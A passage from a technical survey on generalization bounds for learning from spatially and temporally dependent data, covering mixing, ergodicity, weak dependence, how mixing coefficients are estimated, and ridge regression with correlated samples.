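Keeping only points 11 steps apart leaves 910 of the 10,000 observations in a series. On a 100-by-100 grid, the same spacing leaves 10 points in each direction, or 100 in total. Blocking proofs usually need wider gaps. If the correlation at distance $h$ is $0.8^h$, as in the temperature example, it falls below 1/10,000 at 42 steps. That spacing leaves 239 points in the series and 9 on the grid.

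On a grid, more of this loss comes from the data themselves, because each site has many more close neighbours than a point in a series does. For estimating the mean, the 10,000 values in the series are equivalent to 1,111 independent ones, while the 10,000 on the grid are equivalent to only about 89. Keeping just the 100 grid points spaced 11 steps apart and discarding the other 9,900 lowers that figure only to about 68.

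Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, turns this into a theorem for classifiers trained on one image of $n\times n$ pixels. Suppose dependence fades exponentially over a range of $r$ pixels, and the class has VC dimension $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate of every classifier in the class differs from its error rate on suitably spaced pixels by at most a constant times

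$$\frac{r\log(n/\delta)}{n}\sqrt{d\log n}.$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the image therefore counts as $n^2/r^2$ independent pixels. In Young's example, a Sentinel-2 satellite image is 10,000 pixels on each side and has a range of 20 to 50 pixels, so its 100 million pixels count as 40,000 to 250,000 independent ones. Including the theorem's factor of $(\log n)^2$ reduces this to between about 470 and 2,900.

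Young's definition of mixing does not limit the size of the regions, so Bradley's result rules out the Gaussian field with exponentially fading correlation that Young gives as an example. Young's proof only uses the dependence between one pixel and earlier, distant ones. That dependence fades exponentially for such a field, so a narrower definition would repair the theorem.

A matching lower bound shows that no method can always do better. Young divides the image into squares of $r\times r$ pixels, and all pixels in a square have the same features and label, including any label error. The image then contains only $n^2/r^2$ separate examples, and the worst-case excess risk is at least $r\sqrt d/(12n)$.

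Young concludes that the spatial dependence, not the learning algorithm, determines the rate, but the rate also depends on the noise. If each pixel in a square had its own independent label error, a majority vote over the $r^2$ labels would remove most of the noise. Young's simulations use this kind of independent label noise, and Young notes that a linear classifier then finds the best boundary regardless of the spatial structure.

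None of this was designed for convolutional networks trained on a single landscape, and Young's experiments use decision trees and logistic regression. The theorem formally applies to a network that classifies each pixel from the patch around it, but overlapping patches need extra spacing, as overlapping time windows do. With a range of 20 pixels, patches 64 pixels wide would reduce the 2,900 examples to about 1,600. A network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension on the order of a million or more, so the bound would be vacuous.

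### A growing region and a fixed region

A spatial sample can grow in two ways. In growing-region asymptotics, the region expands and the sites stay at least a fixed distance apart. In fixed-region asymptotics, also called infill asymptotics, sites are added within the same region, so they get closer together.

The theorems above need a growing region. As sites are added to a fixed region, the correlation between neighbours rises towards 1, and the number of well-separated sites stops increasing. Suppose the noise on a line of length 1 has variance 1 and correlation $e^{-h/\rho}$ at distance $h$. As evenly spaced sites fill the line, the variance of their average noise approaches that of an average of 5.6 independent values for $\rho=0.1$, and 1.4 for $\rho=1$. A mixing argument doesn't help here, because halving the distance between sites doubles the number of steps dependence takes to fade.

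Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) simulated both cases in *Semiparametric Regression for Spatial Data via Deep Learning*. They trained a network to estimate a mean function from covariates that varied smoothly along a line, with $\rho=1$ and additional independent measurement noise. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated function.

| Observations | Fixed line of length 1 | Growing line (length 10, 20, 30) |
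|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The error on the fixed line cannot fall much further. Even with a known covariance and unlimited observations, no unbiased method can estimate the function's overall level on this line with a variance below 0.67. The limit is 0.06 on the line of length 30.

### Networks that estimate the mean function

The theorem of Li and colleagues covers the model

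$$y(s)=f_0(x(s))+e_1(s)+e_2(s),$$

where $x(s)$ holds the covariates at site $s$, $e_1$ is a Gaussian random field and $e_2$ is independent measurement noise. Both kinds of noise are independent of the covariates. The network is a sparse ReLU network like Schmidt-Hieber's, and $f_0$ is a composition of smooth functions. The theorem bounds the squared error in $f_0$, averaged over the observed sites, and allows for training that stops short of the minimum.

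Dependence enters the bound through $\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma_n^2)/n$, where $\Gamma_n$ is the covariance matrix of $e_1$ at the $n$ sites. For noise of variance 1, this is the sum of a site's squared correlations with all sites, averaged over sites. If the region grows and correlation decays exponentially with distance, this quantity stays bounded, and the rate is Schmidt-Hieber's i.i.d. rate up to logarithmic factors. If the region is fixed, the quantity grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound does not shrink as sites are added. The theorem therefore does not explain the improvement in the first column of the table.

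Li and colleagues state conditions that are too weak. They claim the i.i.d. rate even when $\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma_n^2)$ grows considerably faster than $n$, but in that case their formula gives an error that tends to zero only at a slower rate.

The formula also fails when correlations fade slowly. If they fall like $h^{-1.2}$ on a growing two-dimensional grid, the squared correlations have a finite sum, so for one covariate and smoothness 2 the theorem gives $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithms. But the average of the noise has variance of order $n^{-0.6}$, and no method can estimate even a constant $f_0$ at a faster rate. A safer measure would be the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma_n$, which is the largest variance of any weighted sum of the noise whose squared weights add up to 1. In this example it grows without limit. For nearest-neighbour regression, *Spatial Functional k-Nearest-Neighbour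 Regression under Polynomial Dependence* (2026) derives separate rates for short-range, critical and long-range dependence, in the covariates and in the errors.

Zhan and Datta (2023), in *Neural networks for geospatial data*, assume that the eigenvalues of the noise covariance $\Sigma$ stay between two positive constants. They also build the covariance into the training loss, which becomes

$$\frac1n\,(Y-f(X))^\top Q\,(Y-f(X)),$$

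where $Q$ is the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. In the temperature example, with $u_t$ as the residual at hour $t$, this amounts to replacing $u_t^2$ with $(u_t-0.8u_{t-1})^2/0.36$. On a map, the method puts the sites in an order and subtracts from each residual the part that its nearest earlier neighbours predict. If the covariance is right, what remains of the true errors is independent, so the method creates fresh noise in an arbitrary order.

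For networks with one hidden layer and fixed covariates, Zhan and Datta prove that the estimate converges to any continuous $f_0$. The sites can be irregular, but they must stay a minimum distance apart, so this is again a growing region. The covariance parameters in $Q$ can be wrong, as long as the assumed correlation fades fast enough. The root-mean-square error at the observed covariates is at most of order

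$$\frac{\Lambda_{\text{high}}}{\Lambda_{\text{low}}}\max\left(\text{approximation error},\ \sqrt{\frac{r_n\log n}{n}}\right),$$

where $r_n$ is now the number of hidden units, and the $\Lambda$s bound the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{1/2}Q\Sigma^{1/2}$. With the correct covariance, their ratio is 1.

This proves only that the bound is larger when the covariance is ignored, although Zhan and Datta take it as proof that the errors are larger. For a long AR(1) series with $\rho=0.8$, ordinary least squares has a ratio of 81, which multiplies the bound on the squared error by 6,561. The actual increase in error is much smaller. For estimating a constant, the ordinary average is asymptotically as precise as the weighted estimate. For the coefficient of a covariate that varies independently from site to site, ordinary least squares has about 4.6 times the variance of the weighted estimate. In Zhan and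 Datta's simulations, accounting for the covariance does help, especially when the spatial correlation is strong.

### Repeated maps of the same region

A fixed region becomes much easier to study when there are many maps of it. Madrid Padilla, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dense ReLU Neural Networks for Temporal-Spatial Modeling*, consider $n$ maps with about $m$ observations each:

$$y_{ij}=f^*(x_{ij})+\gamma_i(x_{ij})+\epsilon_{ij}.$$

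Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th location on map $i$, $f^*$ is the long-run average map, $\gamma_i$ is the departure of map $i$ from that average (such as a passing warm front), and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is measurement error. The locations on each map are drawn independently. Locations and noise may depend on those of earlier maps, as long as they are exponentially beta-mixing over time. The theorem does not assume mixing *across* the map, so $\gamma_i$ can be strongly correlated over the whole region.

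For fully connected ReLU networks, the squared error at a random location is at most of order

$$(nm)^{-2p/(2p+K)}+\frac1n,$$

up to logarithms, where $p$ and $K$ are the smoothness and number of inputs of the hardest component of $f^*$. A lower bound shows that, for a large class of compositions, no method can improve on either term. The $1/n$ remains because even infinitely many observations of one map reveal only the sum $f^*+\gamma_i$. With 100 maps and a function of two coordinates with smoothness 2, the terms are equal at 10 observations per map. Beyond that, extra stations help much less than extra maps.

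The first term again includes a large logarithmic factor, $(\log nm)^{7.3}$, which is about 11 million for 100 maps of 100 observations each. Madrid Padilla and colleagues do not claim that this power is the best possible.

When the maps form a time series, their order in time can also make the fresh-noise argument valid again. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, models weekly disease counts at $S$ sites over $T$ weeks. A deep network predicts the distribution of each count from recent counts at that site and its neighbours. If the model for each count given the past is correct, Huang bounds the error of the predicted distributions along the observed series without assuming stationarity or mixing. Like the token-level bounds for language models, this bound applies to the contexts that occurred. Under further conditions, Huang proves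 that the process is beta-mixing and extends the result to an independent copy of the process.

If the counts at different sites in the same week are independent given the past, the sample size is $ST$. If they can depend on each other in any way, it is only $T$. This is unavoidable in general because the counts could be identical at every site. Huang's data cover 47 Japanese prefectures from 1999 to 2024, so the two sample sizes are roughly 64,000 and 1,360. The fitted model's 95% prediction intervals for national totals contained the true total in only 81% to 92% of weeks. Huang points out that these intervals assume independence between prefectures, so the sample size of 64,000 is probably too optimistic.

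| Work | Where the dependence sits | Sampling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Inputs and labels | One growing image | Error rate on an independent draw |
| Li and colleagues | Noise | Growing region | Mean function at the observed covariates |
| Zhan and Datta | Noise | Growing region | Mean function at the observed covariates |
| Madrid Padilla and colleagues | Inputs over time; noise over time and space | Repeated maps of a fixed region | Mean function at a random location |
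| Huang | Past counts used as inputs; counts at different sites | Fixed sites over a growing period | Distribution of the next counts |

### The value at a new location

A mapmaker often wants the actual value at an unvisited site $s_0$, for which the mean function is only a starting point. Zhan and Datta predict it by kriging, the standard method in geostatistics, which adds a weighted sum of the residuals at nearby sites:

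$$\hat Y(s_0)=\hat f(x(s_0))+\sum_i w_i\big(Y(s_i)-\hat f(x(s_i))\big).$$

The weights $w_i$ come from the covariance. This target resembles the conditional risk of a time series because it concerns the particular field that produced the data.

Denser sampling of a fixed region greatly improves predictions between sites, even where it barely improves estimates of the mean function. On a line of length 1 with $\rho=0.5$, known covariance and no measurement error, sites 0.01 apart give an expected squared kriging error of about 0.01 halfway between two neighbours. Halving the spacing halves this error, but the variance of the estimated level never falls below 0.5, however close the sites are.

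Zhan and Datta prove theorems only for $\hat f$, and they test the kriging predictions in simulations and on air-pollution measurements from 719 US locations. In a simulation that sampled a fixed region more and more densely, a network that received functions of the coordinates as extra inputs predicted almost as well as kriging once the sample was large. The theorems for networks therefore leave out the case in which dependence between neighbouring sites is most useful.

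## Theorems on what cannot be learned or checked without assumptions

All these theorems assume something about the dependence, even if only that each step adds fresh noise. But a forecaster usually has just one record to judge that assumption by. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* treats an economic time series as a single random draw from a joint distribution. The statistician hopes that averages over time converge to something informative about that distribution, but this does not always happen.

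### One path, one level

Suppose each thermometer from a factory has its own constant error $M$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A station's readings are then $X_t=M+z_t$, where $z_t$ is the AR(1) temperature. The series is stationary, but the average of one station's readings converges to $M$, not to 0, the expected value of $X_t$. Even a million years of readings from one station contain only one draw of $M$, so we can't use them to estimate how much thermometers differ.

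This doesn't harm the station's own forecasts, because the forecaster can learn $M$ from a long record and subtract it. But the stationary risk averages over all thermometers. The rule that always forecasts zero has a stationary risk of 2, while its long-run loss on a thermometer with $M=0.5$ is 1.25.

Ergodicity rules out such series. A stationary process is ergodic if every event that stays the same when the series shifts in time has probability 0 or 1. Here "$M$ is positive" is such an event, and its probability is one half. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, give an equivalent definition. For any two events $A$ and $B$ about $k$ consecutive values,

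$$\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}P\big(X_1^k\in A,\;X_{i+1}^{i+k}\in B\big)\to P(X_1^k\in A)\,P(X_1^k\in B),$$

where $X_1^k$ stands for $X_1,\dots,X_k$. If both events are "the reading is positive", the left-hand side tends to 1/3 for the thermometers, whereas the right-hand side is 1/4.

Mixing is not necessary for accurate averages. It requires near-independence at every large time gap, while ergodicity requires it only on average over gaps. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a series runs 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The chance that two values are both 1 is one half at even gaps and zero at odd gaps. This averages 1/4, as it would under independence, and the series is ergodic. Its alpha-mixing coefficient is 1/4 at every gap, so the series is not mixing. Yet the average of $n$ values is always within $1/(2n)$ of one half, far closer than for independent tosses.

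### Convergence without a rate

Adams and Nobel proved that if a countable class of sets has finite VC dimension, the largest gap between sample frequency and probability tends to zero for every stationary ergodic process. They show that if the gap did not vanish, the class would label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be infinite. The proof does not use a ghost sample, random signs or blocks.

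The class has to be countable, or well approximated by countable ones. Suppose a point starts at a random place on a circle and moves round it by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. Let the class consist of the full paths, forwards and backwards, of all points on the circle. Any two of these paths are identical or disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. But one path contains every observation and has probability zero, so the gap between its observed frequency and its probability is always 1. Networks on a computer avoid this problem because their weights have finitely many digits, so a network of given size can compute only finitely many functions. For a finite class, the result already follows from the ergodic theorem for single functions.

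No bound that depends only on $n$ and the class can hold for all ergodic processes, because for any $n$ a process can switch between two states so rarely that a record of that length almost certainly shows only one of them. The averages of a single process can also converge arbitrarily slowly. *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes* (2011) cites a result of Shields that for any decreasing function there is an ergodic process whose averages converge more slowly than that function.

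The missing rate matters when the goal is the best possible predictor, not just the best in a fixed class. *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* (Nobel, 1999) shows that no procedure gives consistent regression estimates for every stationary ergodic process of inputs and targets, even if both lie between 0 and 1. Consistent here means that the error relative to the true regression function tends to zero in probability. The same holds for classification with two labels. To approach an arbitrary regression function, the class has to grow with the sample, but slowly enough for the training error to remain reliable. Nobel's theorem implies that every schedule for growing the class fails on some ergodic process.

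Knowing the smoothness of the target in advance can replace an assumption about the mixing rate. *Regression estimation from an individual stable sequence* (2007) describes estimators that are consistent for every ergodic process whose regression function satisfies $|m(x)-m(y)|\le L\|x-y\|$ with a known $L$. On a bounded region, finitely many functions approximate all bounded functions with this property to any given accuracy, so the ergodic theorem is enough to prove consistency. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) develops such an algorithm and states that no convergence rate is guaranteed.

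Forecasting the next value of the same series is harder still. Bailey and Ryabko showed that for any method of forecasting a binary series, there is an ergodic process on which the method's probabilities do not converge to the true ones given the past. *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary...* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2015) shows that no single predictor succeeds on every source that some stationary ergodic model forecasts with vanishing error.

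Assuming beta-mixing gives two results that ergodicity alone does not. Adams and Nobel recount a theorem of Nobel and Dembo that any class with uniform convergence for i.i.d. data also has it for beta-mixing data with the same distribution of single observations, however slowly the coefficients fall. If an upper bound on the coefficients is known, blocking also gives a rate of convergence, which determines how fast the class may grow with the sample size. Assuming only that the coefficients tend to zero gives no guarantee at any particular sample size, because this also holds for a coin that turns over so rarely that a sample of that size would probably show no turn.

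### Which processes allow learning at all

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, dropped stationarity too and asked which input processes allow a learner to succeed for *every* target function. The targets have no noise, so $Y_t=f^*(X_t)$, and success means that the long-run average loss tends to zero as the training sample grows. For a bounded loss, this is possible exactly when

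$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb E\,\hat\mu(A_k)=0$$

for every shrinking sequence of sets $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\dots$ with no point common to all of them. Here $\hat\mu(A)$ is the long-run share of time that the process spends in $A$ (the upper limit, if the share keeps fluctuating). An equivalent condition is easier to picture. However one divides the input space into countably many cells, the share of future time in cells not yet visited must tend to zero as the record grows.

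Every stationary process qualifies, including the thermometer readings, because $\mathbb E\,\hat\mu(A_k)$ is then the probability of $A_k$, which tends to zero. Some processes whose averages never converge also qualify. For example, the inputs could alternate between two distributions in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. The share of time under each distribution would keep swinging between one third and two thirds, but new cells would still become rare.

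The process $X_t=t$ does not qualify, since it visits a new point at every step. Neither does a random walk, which eventually spends almost all its time outside any bounded region. Yet Simchowitz and colleagues proved that least squares estimates the coefficient of a random walk very accurately. Learning arbitrary functions fails on a random walk, but restricting the class of functions can remove the difficulty.

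Learning also becomes easier if the learner sees the correct answer after each forecast, a setting called online learning. A walk that moves one step left or right at each coin toss visits only about 102 different integers in 4,096 steps, so a learner that memorises the answers makes at most about 102 mistakes.

Hanneke calls a learning rule optimistically universal if it succeeds on every process for which *some* rule succeeds. No such rule exists if the predictor stays fixed after training, at least when the inputs are continuous. One exists if the predictor can adjust to later inputs, even without their labels, but few common methods adjust in this way. This is consistent with Nobel's theorem because Hanneke's targets have no noise. Without noise, a single observation in a cell of the input space is informative. Noisy targets require averaging, and dependence can make the averages misleading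 for an arbitrarily long time.

Hanneke left the online case partly open. According to Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Blanchard and co-authors have since shown that an optimistically universal online rule exists. Hanneke and Wang restrict the target to a given class with two labels. Some classes, such as thresholds on a line (1 above some number, 0 below it), are learnable online under every process, but no single rule learns thresholds under all processes. The obstacle is the tree of repeated halvings that made the sequential Rademacher complexity of thresholds so large. If a class has no infinite tree of this kind, one rule works for every process. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which classes with more than two labels are learnable online under every process.

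These results are about eventual success and give no error rate for a network trained on 18,000 observations. Hanneke also proved that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no consistent test can determine whether a process allows learning, so one has to assume that it does.

### A harmless series that does not mix

Stationary mixing processes are a much smaller family than the processes that allow learning, and they leave out some very simple series. Consider

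$$X_t=\tfrac12X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Up to a factor of 2, this is the series of halved coin tosses mentioned in connection with tau-mixing. Values $k$ steps apart have correlation $2^{-k}$, so at 20 steps it is about one in a million. But Andrews (1983), in *First Order Autoregressive Processes and Strong Mixing*, proved that the series is not alpha-mixing for coefficients between 0 and 1/2. Bandyopadhyay (2006), in *A Note on Strong Mixing*, sets out the published version of the proof, which includes 1/2 itself.

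The proof constructs a past event and a future event that stay dependent at every distance. Let $A$ be the event that $X_t$ is below 1/2, which has probability 1/4. After $s$ more steps,

$$X_{t+s}=\text{(a sum determined by the new tosses)}+2^{-s}X_t.$$

The sum takes $2^s$ equally spaced values. If $A$ occurs, then so does the event $B_s$ that $X_{t+s}$ lies in one of the intervals of length $2^{-(s+1)}$ starting at these values. The intervals cover a quarter of the range, so $B_s$ also has probability 1/4. The two events occur together with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if they were independent, and the difference of 3/16 is the same for every $s$.

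At 20 steps, $B_s$ consists of about a million intervals, each about 0.0000005 wide, which is too fine to observe in temperatures recorded to three decimals. If we keep only ten binary places of each value, the recorded number depends on just the last 11 tosses. Values 11 or more steps apart are then exactly independent, so mixing fails only because of finer digits that instruments do not record.

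Andrews also showed that normal, exponential, uniform and Cauchy noise all make a first-order autoregression alpha-mixing. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to each coin toss therefore restores mixing, although the alpha coefficient would still be close to 1/4 for roughly the first 25 steps. Whether a series mixes can depend on a detail that has no effect on forecasts.

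Discrete noise also arises in practice, for example in the bootstrap, which simulates new series by drawing repeatedly from the finite set of a fitted model's errors (Doukhan and Neumann, 2008, *The notion of ψ-weak dependence and its applications to bootstrapping time series*). The usual proofs of mixing fail for such simulated series.

### Weaker conditions on smooth functions

Mixing coefficients compare past and future through all possible events, including $B_s$. Doukhan and Louhichi proposed using only functions that change gradually. In the version that Doukhan and Neumann give, a process is $\psi$-weakly dependent if, for functions $g$ of the past and $h$ of the future with absolute values up to 1,

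$$|\operatorname{Cov}(g,h)|\le\psi\big(k,l,\operatorname{Lip}g,\operatorname{Lip}h\big)\,\epsilon(r),$$

where $g$ and $h$ depend on $k$ and $l$ values, $r$ is the gap between them, $\operatorname{Lip}$ is the steepest slope of a function, and $\epsilon(r)$ tends to zero. Different choices of $\psi$ give different versions of the condition.

The coin-flip series satisfies it. If two copies start from independent pasts and receive the same tosses from then on, the distance between them halves at every step. The expected initial distance is 2/3, so if $h$ depends on one value $r$ steps ahead, its covariance with $g$ is at most $\frac23\operatorname{Lip}(h)\,2^{-r}$. The event $B_s$ falls outside this bound only because its indicator function jumps and so is not Lipschitz.

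The same argument works for nonlinear autoregressions. *Estimation of the autocovariance function with missing observations* (2010) covers $X_t=r(X_{t-1})+\varepsilon_t$, where the slope of the function $r$ never exceeds some $c<1$. The dependence then falls by a factor of $c$ per step for any independent noise with finite mean, discrete or not.

C-mixing, which Kengne and Wade's framework includes, restricts only the function of the future. Hang and Steinwart (2015), in *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems*, require the covariance between any function $\psi$ of the past and a function $h$ of a single value $n$ steps later to be at most

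$$\mathbb E|\psi|\;\big(\max|h|+\|h\|\big)\,d_n,$$

where $\|h\|$ measures roughness, for example by the steepest slope, and $d_n$ tends to zero. Setting $\|h\|=0$ for all functions gives a condition that every phi-mixing process satisfies.

If roughness is measured by slope, the coin-flip series is C-mixing. The Gaussian temperature series is not, because $\psi$ can concentrate on an extremely rare past, which is also why the series is not phi-mixing. The covariance bound for weak dependence averages over pasts, so it covers both series.

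Time-reversed C-mixing allows any function of the future and restricts the function of the earlier value instead. Hang and Steinwart use it for chaotic systems with no randomness after the start, such as expanding maps, one of which doubles an angle at each step. The original C-mixing condition fails for this map because the present angle determines all later ones, so an unrestricted function of the past can single out the starting angles that lead to a given outcome.

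The guarantees under these conditions require long series. If $d_n$ falls exponentially, $n$ observations are equivalent to $n/(4(\log n)^2)$ independent ones in Hang and Steinwart's inequality, so a series of 18,000 is equivalent to 47. The inequality also applies only above a minimum sample size, which grows with the square root of the roughness. For a loss between −1 and 1 with a slope of one million, the minimum is about 49,000 if the constant in front of the exponential is 1.

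Kengne and Wade (2023), in *Deep learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes*, bound the excess risk of networks over the best network in the class. They assume a bounded loss with limited slope and dependence that falls faster than $r^{-3}$ with the time lag $r$. For $n$ observations, the bound's main term is of order $n^{-1/\alpha}$ for any $\alpha>2$, which can approach the usual $n^{-1/2}$. But $n$ must exceed $D^{\alpha/(\alpha-2)}$, where $D$ grows with the depth and the number of nonzero weights. If $D$ is 1,000, a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ requires a million observations, and $n^{-1/2.1}$ requires $10^{63}$.

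### Checking the assumption on one series

Suppose temperatures follow an ordinary AR(1) process, except that each hour the station's average level has a one-in-a-million chance of switching between 0 and 3. This series mixes extremely slowly, but in 98% of 18,000-hour records that start at level 0, the level never changes and the record is an ordinary AR(1) series. A test that correctly reports fast mixing for 95% of ordinary records will therefore wrongly report it for at least 93% of all such records of the switching series. No method can avoid this, because a record in which the level never changes contains no evidence that it can.

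Estimators of mixing coefficients rely on prior assumptions to exclude such cases. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, compare two histograms, one of pairs of windows $k$ steps apart and one of the pairs expected if the windows were independent. Half the total absolute difference between them estimates $\beta(k)$ for windows of that length. Windows of one value are enough for the AR(1) process, but in general the windows must grow with the sample size $n$, more slowly than $\log n$. The proof of convergence assumes that the series is stationary and beta-mixing, and the error bound contains the unknown beta coefficients.

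Such a histogram cannot detect weak dependence. With ten equally likely bins per value and 18,000 independent observations, random variation alone produces an estimated beta coefficient of about 0.03. The coefficient of the temperature series falls below that after about 11 steps. Blocking needs a spacing at which the coefficient is below about 1/18,000, which is roughly 500 times smaller. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate the decay from the first few steps. With windows of five values, the joint histogram has ten billion cells.

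Khaleghi and Lugosi (2023) assume less in *Inferring the Mixing Properties of a Stationary Ergodic Process from a Single Sample-Path*. For any stationary ergodic process, their estimators converge to the sum of all alpha- or beta-mixing coefficients. To estimate individual coefficients, or to test whether they stay below a given curve, they also assume that this sum is finite. The results are asymptotic, so they do not conflict with the example of the rare change of level. A long enough record will contain many changes, but the results do not give the required length.

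*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) uses one path to calculate a confidence interval for the mixing time of a Markov chain with finitely many states. The method needs no prior bound on the mixing time, but the chain must be reversible, meaning that its long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards.

If the coin never turns in 4,096 readings, the interval puts its chance of turning below about 0.00073 per step with 95% confidence. Dependence therefore takes at least about 680 steps to fade by a factor of $e$, with no upper limit on that time. The observer gets this useful warning because the coin's state is directly visible. In the temperature example, the level is hidden, so the observer gets no warning from the record.

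| Work | What it estimates | What one must know beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish | Single beta coefficients | Stationary, beta-mixing | Convergence; error bound contains the unknown coefficients |
| Khaleghi and Lugosi | Sum of alpha or beta coefficients | Stationary, ergodic | Convergence only |
| Khaleghi and Lugosi | Single coefficients | Also that their sum is finite | Convergence only |
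| Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári | Mixing time | Reversible Markov chain with finitely many, observed states | Confidence interval from one finite path |

The Markov property is hard to check. Even with an ever-growing record, no procedure can reliably decide whether a stationary ergodic binary series is a Markov chain of some finite order. Treating a window of past values as the state makes the property more plausible but greatly increases the number of states. A window of 32 temperatures, each sorted into one of ten bins, has $10^{32}$ possible states, and any record would contain only a tiny fraction of them.

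### Trends, seasons, regime changes and long memory

A trend breaks stationarity and can also make dependence look stronger than it is. If the average temperature rises steadily by two standard deviations over a record, readings 100 steps apart have an estimated correlation of about 0.25, even though their deviations from the trend are practically independent. Removing the trend solves this problem if the trend's form is known. An unbounded trend violates even Hanneke's condition, because the inputs keep moving into ranges they have not visited before.

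Seasons are less harmful because they are predictable. A fixed calendar cycle makes a series non-stationary, and a cycle with a random starting point makes it stationary but not mixing, like the alternating zeros and ones. In either case, a forecaster can subtract the cycle or give the network the date as an input, and the mixing condition then only has to hold for what remains.

A series with regime changes can still be stationary and exponentially mixing, but it may provide few nearly independent blocks. If a series switches between two regimes with probability 0.001 per hour, 18,000 hours contain about 18 stretches. For the beta coefficient to fall below 1/18,000, the blocks must be about 4,550 hours apart, which leaves three blocks. If the next regime is of a new kind, past mixing does not help, and the bound must include the discrepancy between past and future risk.

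In a series with long memory, correlations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. Take a Gaussian series in which values $k$ steps apart have correlation $(1+k)^{-0.4}$. Its mean can be estimated from 18,000 observations only about as precisely as from 24 independent ones, and halving the standard error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent data. The series is ergodic but not alpha-mixing. The averages of two long neighbouring stretches have a correlation of about 0.52 however long the stretches are, and any fixed gap between them becomes negligible if they are long enough, so the alpha coefficient never falls below about 0.086. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* cites persistence in financial models as a reason to doubt alpha-mixing, and notes that models of telecommunications traffic increasingly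 use long memory.

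## Exact calculations for linear regression with correlated samples

The theorems so far give upper bounds, which can be far larger than the error. In a simple enough model, one can calculate the error itself, even with more parameters than examples. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) does this for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. Its formulas are exact in the limit where the numbers of parameters and examples grow at a fixed ratio, and they agree closely with the paper's simulations.

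### Separate correlations for features, samples and noise

Suppose a station records $p$ weather variables every hour and uses them to estimate the concentration of a pollutant in the same hour. The true relation is $y_t=\bar w^\top x_t+\varepsilon_t$, and from $n$ hours of data ridge regression picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n(y_t-w^\top x_t)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance between variable $i$ at hour $t$ and variable $j$ at hour $s$ is $\Sigma_{ij}K_{ts}$, where $\Sigma$ describes covariance across variables and $K$ describes covariance across hours. The noise is independent of the inputs, and its covariance between hours $t$ and $s$ is $\sigma^2K'_{ts}$. In a stationary series, $K$ and $K'$ have ones on the diagonal.

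The two most important cases are matched and independent noise. Noise is matched if $K'=K$, for example when it comes from an unmeasured influence that persists as long as the weather does. It is independent if $K'$ is the identity matrix, as with random instrument error. The examples below use exponential correlations, $K_{ts}=e^{-|t-s|/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the correlation length. The temperature series with $\rho=0.8$ has $\xi=4.48$, and $\xi=100$ corresponds to $\rho=0.99$.

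The model does not cover forecasting the temperature from its own past, because there the noise becomes part of later inputs and the covariance of overlapping windows is not a product.

### Effective ridge and degrees of freedom

A penalty shrinks the fitted weights towards zero. Having few examples also shrinks them on average, even without a penalty, because $n$ examples cannot determine more than $n$ weights. The effective ridge $\kappa$ combines both effects into the single penalty that would cause the same average shrinkage if the covariance of the inputs were known exactly. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, the fit recovers on average a fraction $s/(s+\kappa)$ of the true weight. The sum of these fractions over all directions is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of weights the data determine.

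A second effective ridge, $\tilde\kappa$, plays the same role for patterns over time. The two are the solution of

$$\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-1}=\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}K(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-1}=\frac{\lambda}{\kappa\tilde\kappa},$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. All three expressions equal the degrees of freedom per example. With matched noise, the excess risk on an independent test example is

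$$\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\bar w^\top\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-2}\bar w+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-2}}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-1}}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}K^2(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-2}}{\operatorname{Tr}K(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-1}}.$$

The first term comes from the part of the signal that the model fails to fit, and the second comes from fitting the noise. For other kinds of noise, $KK'$ replaces $K^2$ in the numerator of the second term only.

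### What happens when the model fits every example

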